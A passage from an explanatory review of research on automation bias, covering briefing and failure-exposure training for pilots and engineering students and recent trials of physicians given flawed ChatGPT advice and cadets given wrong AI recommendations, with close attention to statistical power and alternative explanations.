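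Kupfer and colleagues report two benefits of the warning itself. Participants checked more and rated their own decisions higher. The higher ratings are weak evidence of better decisions, because two of the four rating questions asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. A participant who had checked more would score higher on those questions even after choosing the wrong people.

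The warning also differed from Skitka's briefing. It described the system's errors but did not mention that people tend to over-rely on such systems or explain omission and commission errors. All of Skitka's students, including those with normal instructions, had heard that their aid could be wrong. The later experiment therefore supports telling users about a system's errors and instructing them to check, over doing neither. It does not show whether describing automation bias further helps people who already know that the system makes mistakes.

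## Giving professional aircrews the same training

Airline pilots may have relied on cockpit aids for years, so a briefing may have to change habits that students don't have. While Skitka's group tested the briefing on students in Illinois, the researchers at NASA Ames ran a companion experiment with 48 experienced airline pilots. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published it in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*.

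The aircrew experiment again tested both training about automation bias and display prompts to verify what the automation indicated. Neither had a detectable effect on the pilots' errors. The pilots flew the mini-ACFS, the part-task simulator from the accountability experiment, but this time in 24 two-person crews.

### A second pilot in the cockpit

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. But they do not watch independently, because they look at the same displays, hear the same alerts and may each assume that the other is checking. If each pilot missed 40% of the events that an aid failed to announce, both could therefore miss the same event more often than the 16% of the time expected if they watched independently.

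Earlier psychology research gave Skitka reasons to expect that a partner could either reduce or increase automation bias. People often perform better when others are present, but they also tend to try less hard when they share a task. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Robert Zajonc had proposed in 1965 that the presence of others strengthens whatever response is already dominant. Skitka reasoned that a partner should make people more vigilant if their dominant response is to watch the instruments. By the same logic, a partner could make pilots trust the alerting system more if trusting it is already their dominant response.

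The aircrew experiment could not measure how much the second pilot helped, because no pilot flew alone. The only solo pilots available for comparison had flown in the earlier accountability experiment. They were different people, tested at a different time and given different instructions, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of having a second pilot or make one appear where none existed.

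The student experiment did compare people working alone with pairs, and it found no difference in errors. That is better evidence about pairs in general, but student pairs are a poor model of an airline crew. The student co-pilots were doing multiplication problems, and nobody had trained them to question a colleague, whereas airlines train crews to monitor and challenge each other. Skitka concludes from the two experiments that automation bias remains a problem in two-person crews. Crews still made the errors, which is enough to support that conclusion, but neither experiment shows whether a second airline pilot reduces them.

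### What did predict the pilots' errors

The best predictors of errors were how important the event was and how the crew performed on a control leg, a part of the simulated trip that served as a baseline.

The first result suggests that crews differed from one another in ways that the training did not change. Some crews were probably more careful or knew the displays better. An airline could therefore use a simulator session to identify the crews who need the most help, but the result does not show what kind of help would work.

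The importance of an event probably matters because pilots have limited attention. A wrong altitude can kill everyone on board, while a wrong radio frequency is usually a nuisance, so it makes sense to check the altitude more often. If that is the explanation, some omission errors came from reasonable priorities rather than blind trust in the automation. The explanation fits commission errors less well, because nearly all the solo pilots in the accountability experiment had acted on a false message about an engine fire, which is among the most important events in a cockpit. Pilots may be more likely to notice an important event that an aid hasn't reported because they are already watching for it, but when an aid announces an emergency, its importance may make them act before they have checked.

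Phantom memories of signs confirming a fire also recurred, and Mosier and colleagues cite both experiments with pilots as evidence of them. Having a second pilot did not prevent these memories. Two pilots who expect the same signs may both believe they saw them, or one may accept the other's account. Such memories could weaken a briefing as well as accountability, because a pilot who falsely remembers seeing the evidence will also believe that he or she followed the advice to look for it.

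### The chance of detecting an effect

With 24 crews, the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from the training, so its result doesn't necessarily mean that the training fails on professionals. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result when an effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

The student experiment gives a plausible effect size of 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a few minutes of instruction. Briefed crews followed 1.25 fewer wrong directives than crews with normal instructions, and the standard deviation within those two groups was about 1.67.

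Statistical power also depends on how many crews were in each group. Skitka does not give the group sizes, but 24 crews allow at most 12 in each of two equal groups, or eight in each of three. The crew is the right unit to count because two pilots in one cockpit share most of their errors. For example, shutting down the engine is one error for the whole crew.

With *n* crews in each group, the test statistic would average about 0.75 × √(*n*/2). For 12 crews per group that is 1.84, below the 2.07 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. So even if the training worked as well on pilots as on students, the experiment would miss the effect more than half the time.

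| Crews in each group | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.75 standard deviations | Effect needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (24 crews in three groups) | 29% | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 12 (24 crews in two groups) | 42% | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 29 (58 crews in two groups) | 80% | 0.75 standard deviations |

On the students' scale, an effect of 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations is a reduction in commission errors of half to two-thirds. The experiment could probably have detected an effect that large. To have a good chance of detecting the one-third reduction seen in students, the researchers would have needed 58 crews, or 116 airline pilots, just to compare two groups.

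The size of the effect in students is uncertain. If it were about 0.25 standard deviations, the lower end of its confidence interval, an experiment with 12 crews per group would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it. If it were about 1.25, the upper end, the chance would be a little over 80%.

The researchers could have improved these odds by adjusting for each crew's performance on the control leg. If that performance explained a quarter of the variation among crews, the adjustment would have raised the chance of detection only from 42% to about 52%, or from 29% to about 36% with the smaller groups.

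Other features of a realistic flight have the opposite effect. Each student crew faced six wrong directives, and a count out of six is much more informative than a single yes or no. Suppose that all 12 untrained crews shut down an engine after a false fire message, while four of the 12 trained crews did not. An airline would welcome that improvement. Yet if the training had no effect, all four exceptions would still fall in the same group by chance about 9% of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

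### Settled habits or too few pilots

The null result could mean that this kind of training does not work on experts because their habits are too settled for a briefing to change. It could also mean that the training works about as well on pilots as on students, but the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

The non-significant result is only weak evidence that the training had no effect. If the training had no effect, such a result would occur 95% of the time. According to the power calculation, it would still occur 58% of the time with 12 crews per group if the training worked as well as it did on students. Someone who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should therefore be only about 62% confident that the training had no effect, or 57% confident with eight crews per group.

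Other findings give reason to take the first reading seriously. Pilots with more experience made more errors of this kind in the accountability experiment. Mosier and colleagues also review a study outside aviation that found a similar split between experts and novices. In that study, Lehner and others (2008) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which participants working on an intelligence problem listed the possible explanations and the evidence for each in a table. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in participants with no experience of intelligence analysis.

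A briefing may also target the wrong weakness in experts. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found in 2007 that pilots who failed to notice an inappropriate autopilot mode had often looked at the display that showed it. They missed the problem because they misunderstood how the system worked, so telling them to check the display would not have helped much. The W/PANES students had an easier task, because a gauge with its needle outside the red zone needs little interpretation.

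But experienced people can learn to assess situations better. Mosier and colleagues also describe a training programme by Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1997) that improved army commanders' assessments of a battlefield. The commanders explained how they understood the situation, judged how reliable that explanation was, and considered alternatives. They therefore practised criticising their own reasoning instead of only receiving a warning. The programme did not involve an automated aid, so it is not direct evidence about automation bias, but it is evidence against the idea that settled habits make training useless.

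A third possibility is that the pilots already knew most of what the training covered. The pilots in the accountability experiment, for example, knew the right rule about fire messages but had not applied it. If pilots without the special training also knew the rule, the two groups differed less in what they knew than the student groups did. The training could then help people who have never heard the advice but add little for airline pilots.

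The second reading, that the experiment was too small, seems safer to act on. It assumes only that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, not that the training works. An airline that wanted a stronger test could recruit more crews or plant more failures per crew. Planting more failures would be cheaper, but frequent failures would make the aid visibly unreliable, and pilots might start checking for that reason alone. Spreading the failures over several simulator sessions would partly avoid this.

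The evidence about display prompts is a little more consistent. The prompts had no detectable effect on pilots or students. The student experiment was four times as large as the one with pilots, with 48 crews who saw the prompt and 48 who did not.

### What Mosier and colleagues recommended in 2012

Eleven years later, Mosier and colleagues made recommendations on pilot training in their report to the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency was preparing for NextGen, its modernisation of air traffic control, in which pilots would rely more on automation to follow precise routes and keep their distance from other aircraft.

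They write that merely warning people about biases "is not sufficient to eradicate them". For this they cite work on human judgment more generally, by Fischhoff in 1982 and by Block and Harper in 1991, rather than the null result with aircrews. Eradication is a high standard, and two results suggest that a warning can help without meeting it. The student briefing reduced commission errors by about a third. In another study in their review, Wickens and others warned people about bias in a simulated intelligence task and stressed how old each piece of information was. Participants gave more appropriate weight to recent information but still relied too much on what they had learned first.

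The 2012 report recommends adding several things to a warning:

- **Feedback and practice.** Trainees should see evidence of their own predictable errors, learn why they occur, and then practise a different way of deciding. A pilot who has just shut down a healthy engine in a simulator can no longer assume that only other pilots do so.
- **Knowledge of the system.** Pilots should learn how the automation works and where to find the data behind it, as well as which buttons to press. In a 2003 study by Casner, students at a professional pilot academy received 18 hours of classroom teaching on cockpit automation. They averaged between 82% and 91% on a written exam and a check flight.
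- **Questions about the diagnosis.** Crews should ask whether a conspicuous signal has influenced them too much, whether they have looked for evidence against their first diagnosis, and what information is still missing. The report adapts these questions from a 12-item checklist for business decisions by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony.
- **Cross-checking between pilots.** People rarely recognise their own biases, so each pilot should use these questions to examine the other's reasoning.

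The report also recommends building accountability into airline culture and including automation failures in training.

The aircrew experiment's null result does not count against recommending cross-checking, even though crews of two still made automation errors. The crews had a second pilot present, but the experiment did not test giving that pilot a specific cross-checking job, such as asking "What would we expect to see if this message were false?" A co-pilot who has to ask that question has a reason to look at the other fire indicators.

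Too many questions could do harm, though. In a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, participants had to think of either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Thinking of two reduced hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was bound to happen, but thinking of ten increased it, apparently because participants took the difficulty of finding alternatives as a sign that there were none. A crew under time pressure would probably do better with one or two good questions than with a long list.

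The evidence behind these recommendations is uneven. Casner's results show that student pilots can learn how automation works, but neither the exam nor the check flight tested whether they would resist a false message. The studies of hindsight and confirmation bias did not involve cockpit aids. Mosier and colleagues note that debiasing techniques have had limited success and that their effects vary from one bias to another. They found that techniques worked best when tailored to a specific bias, so success against hindsight bias is a weak reason to expect success against automation bias.

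## Practice, and training in which the aid fails

Experience may teach people more than orders and briefings do. Trainees can get more practice with an aid, or they can undergo failure exposure, in which the aid fails during training. Practice alone seems to help little. Failure exposure produced some of the largest improvements in this research, but mainly against the kind of failure that trainees had already experienced.

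### The limits of practice

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant in some conditions, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others.

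Participants were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures when its reliability was constant. Most people practise on equipment that works about equally well from day to day. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that failures alone keep people alert, because some participants in the constant-reliability conditions had a routine that often missed malfunctions. Changes in reliability may matter more than the number of failures.

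Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They find it in experts as well as novices and write that it "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Practice can make the manual tasks easier, which should free some attention, but people may not use that attention to watch a device that rarely fails. If competition for attention is the cause, practice in dividing attention between tasks should help more than repeating the tasks.

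Participants in such experiments get very little practice compared with an airline career. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, designed an experiment with 120 non-pilots to compare 30 minutes of training on the automation with 60 minutes. But the review's finding about experts, and the higher error rates of experienced pilots in the accountability experiment, suggest that years of ordinary use do not solve the problem either.

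### A simulated life-support system

In a series of experiments published from 2006 onwards, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested training in which the aid fails. Their participants were engineering students, not pilots, and used AutoCAMS, a program that simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and carbon dioxide within set limits, and normally runs by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, the student has to identify the cause and send the right repair order.

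The students had an aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), which turned on an alarm when it detected a fault and displayed a diagnosis with a recommended repair. If the alarm failed to sound, students could make an omission error, and if the diagnosis was false, they could make a commission error.

Students could check the aid by looking at tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds. The computer therefore recorded which readings each student had opened, and the researchers could compare this list with the readings needed to test the diagnosis. Skitka's experiment with the bias briefing had no such record.

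Two side tasks kept the students busy. They had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Checking a diagnosis also took more knowledge than checking a gauge in Skitka's task, because students had to know which readings were relevant and how they should relate to one another.

### Training with missed alarms

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing an aid's failures adds anything to a warning about them. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students learned to find and repair faults without the aid in a four-hour session. On another day they trained with it for three 20-minute units, which included ten faults.

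The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for one group but failed to announce two of the ten faults for the other. Students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done, so the second group could hardly overlook the missed alarms.

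The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. For the last fault it turned on the alarm but gave a false diagnosis.

| Failure during the test | Type of error | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm (fault 10) | Omission | 80% | 18% |
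| Second missed alarm (fault 13) | Omission | 22% | 18% |
| False diagnosis (fault 14) | Commission | about 74% | about 74% |

Exposure made a very large difference at the first missed alarm. Most students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault, even though they had heard the warning earlier the same day. The groups were tiny, however. The percentages fit eight students out of ten in one group and two out of eleven in the other, which means the researchers left a couple of students out of this comparison. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but its true size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 81 percentage points.

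The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, because the students without exposure had improved. They had evidently learned from the first missed alarm in the test what the other group had learned in training. The thirteenth fault could also have been easier to spot than the tenth, but this is less likely because the exposed students did equally well on both.

People may therefore learn the lesson anyway the first time the aid fails at work. Training in which the aid fails lets them learn it where the failure is harmless. The value of this training depends on how much harm that first failure at work would do.

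The exposed students also checked more readings while the alarm was off. In the two minutes before a fault, they opened an average of 19.1 readings per minute, compared with 14.4 in the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The amount of checking does not explain very well who caught the first missed alarm, since students who noticed the fault had not checked significantly more beforehand than those who did not. However, with about 20 students, the comparison could easily have missed a real link. Exposed students may also have done better because they looked at more useful readings, or because they had learned to recognise a fault without an alarm.

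### The false diagnosis at the end

Exposure to missed alarms did not help students with the false diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students (about 74%) sent the wrong repair order, and the errors were spread almost evenly over the two groups. Bahner and colleagues had predicted this because they expected students to treat the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, so that failures of one would not make students suspicious of the other.

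The error rates alone are not a clean test of that prediction, because the false diagnosis came last, after both groups had been through two missed alarms in the test itself. The equal error rates show that missed alarms in general did little to protect students from a false diagnosis, but they show little about the effect of missed alarms in training.

Comparing the groups' checking during the first nine faults is fairer, because only one group had experienced any failures by then. Students in both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to the diagnosis before sending a repair order, with no significant difference between the groups. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the exposed students did not begin checking every diagnosis.

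Students who checked more thoroughly were less likely to make this error. Those who later rejected the false diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. The researchers did not assign the amount of checking, so more capable students may both have checked more and understood the readings better. Still, the difference was large, and it appeared before the aid first failed in the test.

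### Training with false diagnoses

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already run a similar experiment, which they presented in 2006 and published in a journal in 2008. They again warned 24 participants that the aid could fail, and again only some of them saw it fail in training. In this experiment, though, the alarm always worked, and the aid gave false diagnoses instead.

In the test that followed, participants who had experienced false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning, but they did not look at more readings while the alarm was off. According to Bahner and colleagues, the experience made participants less complacent about the diagnoses but not about the alarm.

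The researchers found the second half of that result in an exploratory analysis and had not set out to test it. Such findings can easily be due to chance. The experiment with missed alarms makes this one more credible, because the researchers predicted the corresponding pattern and then found it. But they predicted partly that exposure would have no effect on diagnoses, and a small experiment often fails to detect a real effect.

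It is less clear whether exposure to false diagnoses reduced commission errors in the mirror experiment. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the experiment's participants (five of 24) followed a false diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference would be statistically significant only if all five were in the group without exposure. With a split of four to one, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about errors, although its evidence about checking is good.

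### Separate lessons for separate functions

Earlier research gave reason to expect a broader effect. In a 1996 study of a simulated process-control task, Muir and Moray found that distrust of one part of an automated system spread to other parts. In Berlin it apparently did not spread, even though one device provided both functions. Research on warning systems similarly distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when none appears. A device that often misses problems gives people reason to rely on it less, but not necessarily to doubt the warnings it gives.

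Bahner and colleagues regard this as sensible behaviour. A missed alarm is evidence about the alarm's reliability, and a student who responded by doubting every diagnosis would waste time. In their experiment, students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

A simpler explanation is that the training taught skills more than distrust. Students who trained with missed alarms practised finding unannounced faults, and an experimenter told them how many they had found. They got no practice in catching a diagnosis that conflicted with the readings, and learning to scan the instruments between alarms does not teach that skill. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling trainees about a missed alarm afterwards, without giving them the chance to find the fault themselves.

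Both explanations support the recommendation by Bahner and colleagues that training include failures of every function of an aid. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test such a course. AFIRA had only two functions, and a trainer could stage both failures in an afternoon. Devices with many functions can fail in many more ways, so training for them would take more work.

### First and second failures

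A larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), produced clearer evidence about commission errors. It tested 88 engineering students on a revised version of the same simulation. The later article by Manzey and colleagues reports the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The students first spent about four hours learning to identify faults by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test to take part. They then received a more automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. The experimenters told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it.

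For half the students, the aid gave a false diagnosis of the first fault. A student who accepted it would soon find out, because a wrong repair left the alarm on. For the other half, the aid began with correct diagnoses. All the students then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the aid gave a false one at the end. To keep students from guessing when the end was near, the experimenters told all of them that the session would last five half-hour blocks, though it lasted one or four.

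The table gives the number of students who followed the false diagnosis at the end. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

| Experience before the final failure | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 (27%) | 3 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 (0%) | 2 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure of the aid cut the error rate from about 20% to about 5%, preventing roughly one error for every six students. Everyone had heard the same warning, so experiencing the failure must have added something the warning did not.

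The published analysis uses a chi-squared test and puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 3%. That test is only approximate when there are few errors, and an exact calculation gives about 4.9%, just under the usual 5% limit. If one more exposed student had followed the false diagnosis, the result would not have been significant.

The researchers had also expected students to become careless after a long run of correct diagnoses. They reasoned that each correct diagnosis would increase trust, so students would check less and see no harm from it because the aid kept being right. The error counts do not support this. Students without an earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A two-hour session may be too short for such carelessness to develop.

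### How long the effect lasts

To see how the effect changed over time, the researchers followed the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours. Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. The researchers hid this question among others about the life-support system so that students would not guess the study's purpose.

An early false diagnosis by the aid reduced trust sharply. Trust then recovered slowly, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. When the aid failed again at the end, trust fell by less than it had after the first failure.

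Students who had experienced the early failure checked the aid more thoroughly than the others through all four blocks, even as trust recovered. They opened an average of 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Asking these students how much they trusted the aid would therefore have misled a trainer about whether they were still checking it.

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects what they say about their trust. The checking data support this over two hours, but the error data are less reassuring. After five correct diagnoses, six students without an earlier failure made the error, compared with none of the students who had experienced one. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were three and two. There were too few errors to tell whether the benefit had faded or the gap had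 narrowed by chance.

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months and years in real jobs, while a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours. In this experiment, the early and final failures came in the same session, with the same equipment and experimenter. An operator who first encounters a failure months after training has much more time to forget the training and sees many more correct diagnoses in between.

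The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This can be reconciled with the Berlin results, which Manzey also worked on, if "prevented" means eliminated. Training had an effect in Berlin, but two exposed students still followed the false diagnosis, and exposure to missed alarms left most students open to a false one.

### Students who checked everything and still followed the aid

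Click records from the Berlin experiments show that many students accepted a diagnosis after opening every reading they needed to see that it was false. The usual explanation for commission errors, that the person did not check, does not fit these cases.

This first came up in the experiment with missed alarms, where about 20% of those who followed the false diagnosis, only three or four students, had looked at all the relevant information. Manzey and colleagues then found many more such students in the first of the two experiments in their 2012 article, which had 56 engineering students.

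Three groups of 14 students each used a different version of the aid. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed them. A fourth group had no aid. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a false one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the false diagnosis. The rate did not differ significantly between the three versions.

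Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not too hard for people with this training. Skitka's experiments did not allow this comparison for commission errors.

Relying on the aid had not taken away the students' ability to diagnose faults, either. When the researchers removed the aid in the last block, the students identified faults as accurately as they had at the beginning, and faster. The group with the most automated version did not improve at keeping the oxygen level stable by hand, which the aid had been doing for them. But they did not need that skill to reject a false diagnosis.

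Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept checking, as they had been trained to, but no longer paid attention to what the readings meant.

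Time spent on a reading is indirect evidence of attention, so the researchers added a more direct test to the experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had indicated. Eleven students had followed the false diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
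- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened all of them and reported them correctly, but could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

Of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, 73 could recall all the readings they had checked, so poor memory alone does not explain the answers of those who accepted it.

Three of the four students who looked without seeing said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal. It had been much lower, but the aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow. This resembles the airline pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire. In Berlin, the click records show that the students had opened the right reading, and the questions came immediately afterwards. Their memories therefore had less time to change, which makes it more likely that they never took in the number. Some of them may still have worked out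 their answer from the diagnosis they had just accepted.

| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Of these, had opened all the information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, missed alarms in training | 17 of 23 (74%) | 3 or 4 |
| Manzey and colleagues, three versions of the aid | 18 of 42 (43%) | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, first and second failures | 11 of 88 (13%) | 5 |

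Across the experiments, about two in five of the students who followed a false diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to check it. The error rate varied widely between experiments, although the simulation was much the same. Half of the 88 students had already seen a false diagnosis, which helped them, but even the others followed one only 20% of the time. The students had also passed a practical test before taking part, and some false diagnoses may have been easier to disprove than others. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often people in another job would follow false advice.

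The finding also shows the limits of an order to verify. Some students obeyed it, at least by opening the right displays, but did not take in what the displays showed. Telling them to check more would not have helped, because they had no relevant displays left to open. They might have done better if they had first had to write down what each reading should be if the diagnosis were correct, and then compare it with the actual value, but the Berlin researchers did not test this. An employer who recorded only whether staff had opened the right displays would have counted all of these students as having verified the diagnosis.

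## Recent tests with AI-trained physicians and military cadets

The aids in the cockpit and life-support experiments displayed a short message or a diagnosis. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a page of reasons for its answer and reply to objections. These explanations could make its errors easier to spot or more convincing, so results with older aids may not apply to language models.

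Two recent studies tested people who already had some education in AI. One gave physicians advice from a language model, with errors added. The other compared military cadets with the public, using advice that did not come from a language model. Neither study randomly assigned participants to training. A few experiments from 2026 come closer to doing so.

### Forty-four physicians with an AI course

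*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

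According to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the planted errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

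| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted loss (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was twice the average loss, or about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points on the leading diagnosis. However, a physician who caught one error might have begun to doubt correct recommendations, in which case part of the loss would come from the cases without errors.

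### What the physicians' results leave open

Every physician had taken a course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. The physicians lost 14 points overall, but untrained physicians might have lost the same amount or more. The trial does show that a language model's errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of instruction about such models.

According to their registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers set out to measure automation bias among doctors who use ChatGPT, not to test training. Participants were required to have at least ten hours of language-model training, according to another listing of the trial, DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Measuring the effect of a course would take four groups, because both trained and untrained physicians would have to be split between correct and flawed advice.

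The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, which makes the loss itself harder to interpret. Qazi's comparison group received correct advice, whereas the one in Skitka's basic experiment had no aid. A physician who could not have solved a case alone would get it right with correct advice and wrong without it, and so would lose points on a flawed case even after ignoring ChatGPT completely.

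That could account for much of the gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, which 58 trained physicians completed. Those with a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. If the group given flawed advice in Qazi's trial matched the other group on the rest of the cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the three cases with flawed advice. That is well above 42.6%, so flawed advice may have been better than none. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

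Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole loss to automation bias. Some physicians probably did follow wrong advice against their own better judgment, but neither outcome in the table shows how many. If the researchers had asked each physician for a diagnosis before showing the advice, they could have counted how often a correct answer changed to the planted wrong one.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) did record how 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case both before and after consulting a chatbot. The students had first heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI. After they consulted the chatbot, accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students apparently could not tell whether its influence had helped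 or harmed their answers. But again everyone had heard the lecture, so nobody can say how many students would have got worse without it.

### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared West Point cadets who had AI education with members of the public who mostly had less of it. The researchers tested 236 cadets in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, whom two of the researchers had surveyed in 2022. To match the cadets, they included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

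Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received a recommendation supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

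The "AI" advice was a short statement that an algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. No language model was involved, and the advice included no reasoning for participants to judge, so it was closer to a cockpit alert than to a chatbot's answer.

For the main analysis, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see all three features and therefore verify the advice. They estimated the difference between the groups with a logit model, which predicts the odds of an outcome, here following wrong AI advice. The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937, with a standard error of 0.371. To turn this into probabilities:

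- Raising *e* to the power −0.937 gives 0.39, so a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were 39% of those of a similar member of the public. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.
- The model's average predicted probability for the public is 18.2%, which is odds of 0.182 ÷ 0.818, or about 0.22.
- Multiplying by 0.39 gives odds of about 0.087, or a probability of 8.0%.

Kahn and colleagues report almost the same average for cadets, 8.3%, with a confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%. The interval for the public is 15.0% to 21.3%. Cadets therefore followed wrong advice about once in 12 opportunities, and the public a little more than once in six.

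The paper also gives raw rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. These are about half as high because the same kind of error is divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those rounds.

Even the higher rates may understate how often wrong advice changed a correct answer. The researchers write that they considered only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their total for the public is 1,592 rounds. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, only about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice of any kind. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the advice agreed with it.

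In the practice rounds, 52% of the public's answers and 77% of the cadets' were correct. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, wrong advice led the public to change roughly 35% of their correct answers and the cadets to change roughly 10% of theirs. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest the cadets' real advantage could be larger than the published one.

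### Other explanations for the cadets' advantage

All cadets at West Point learn about working with AI, and the theme of the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think this education may explain the result. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
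| Where they were recruited | West Point | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
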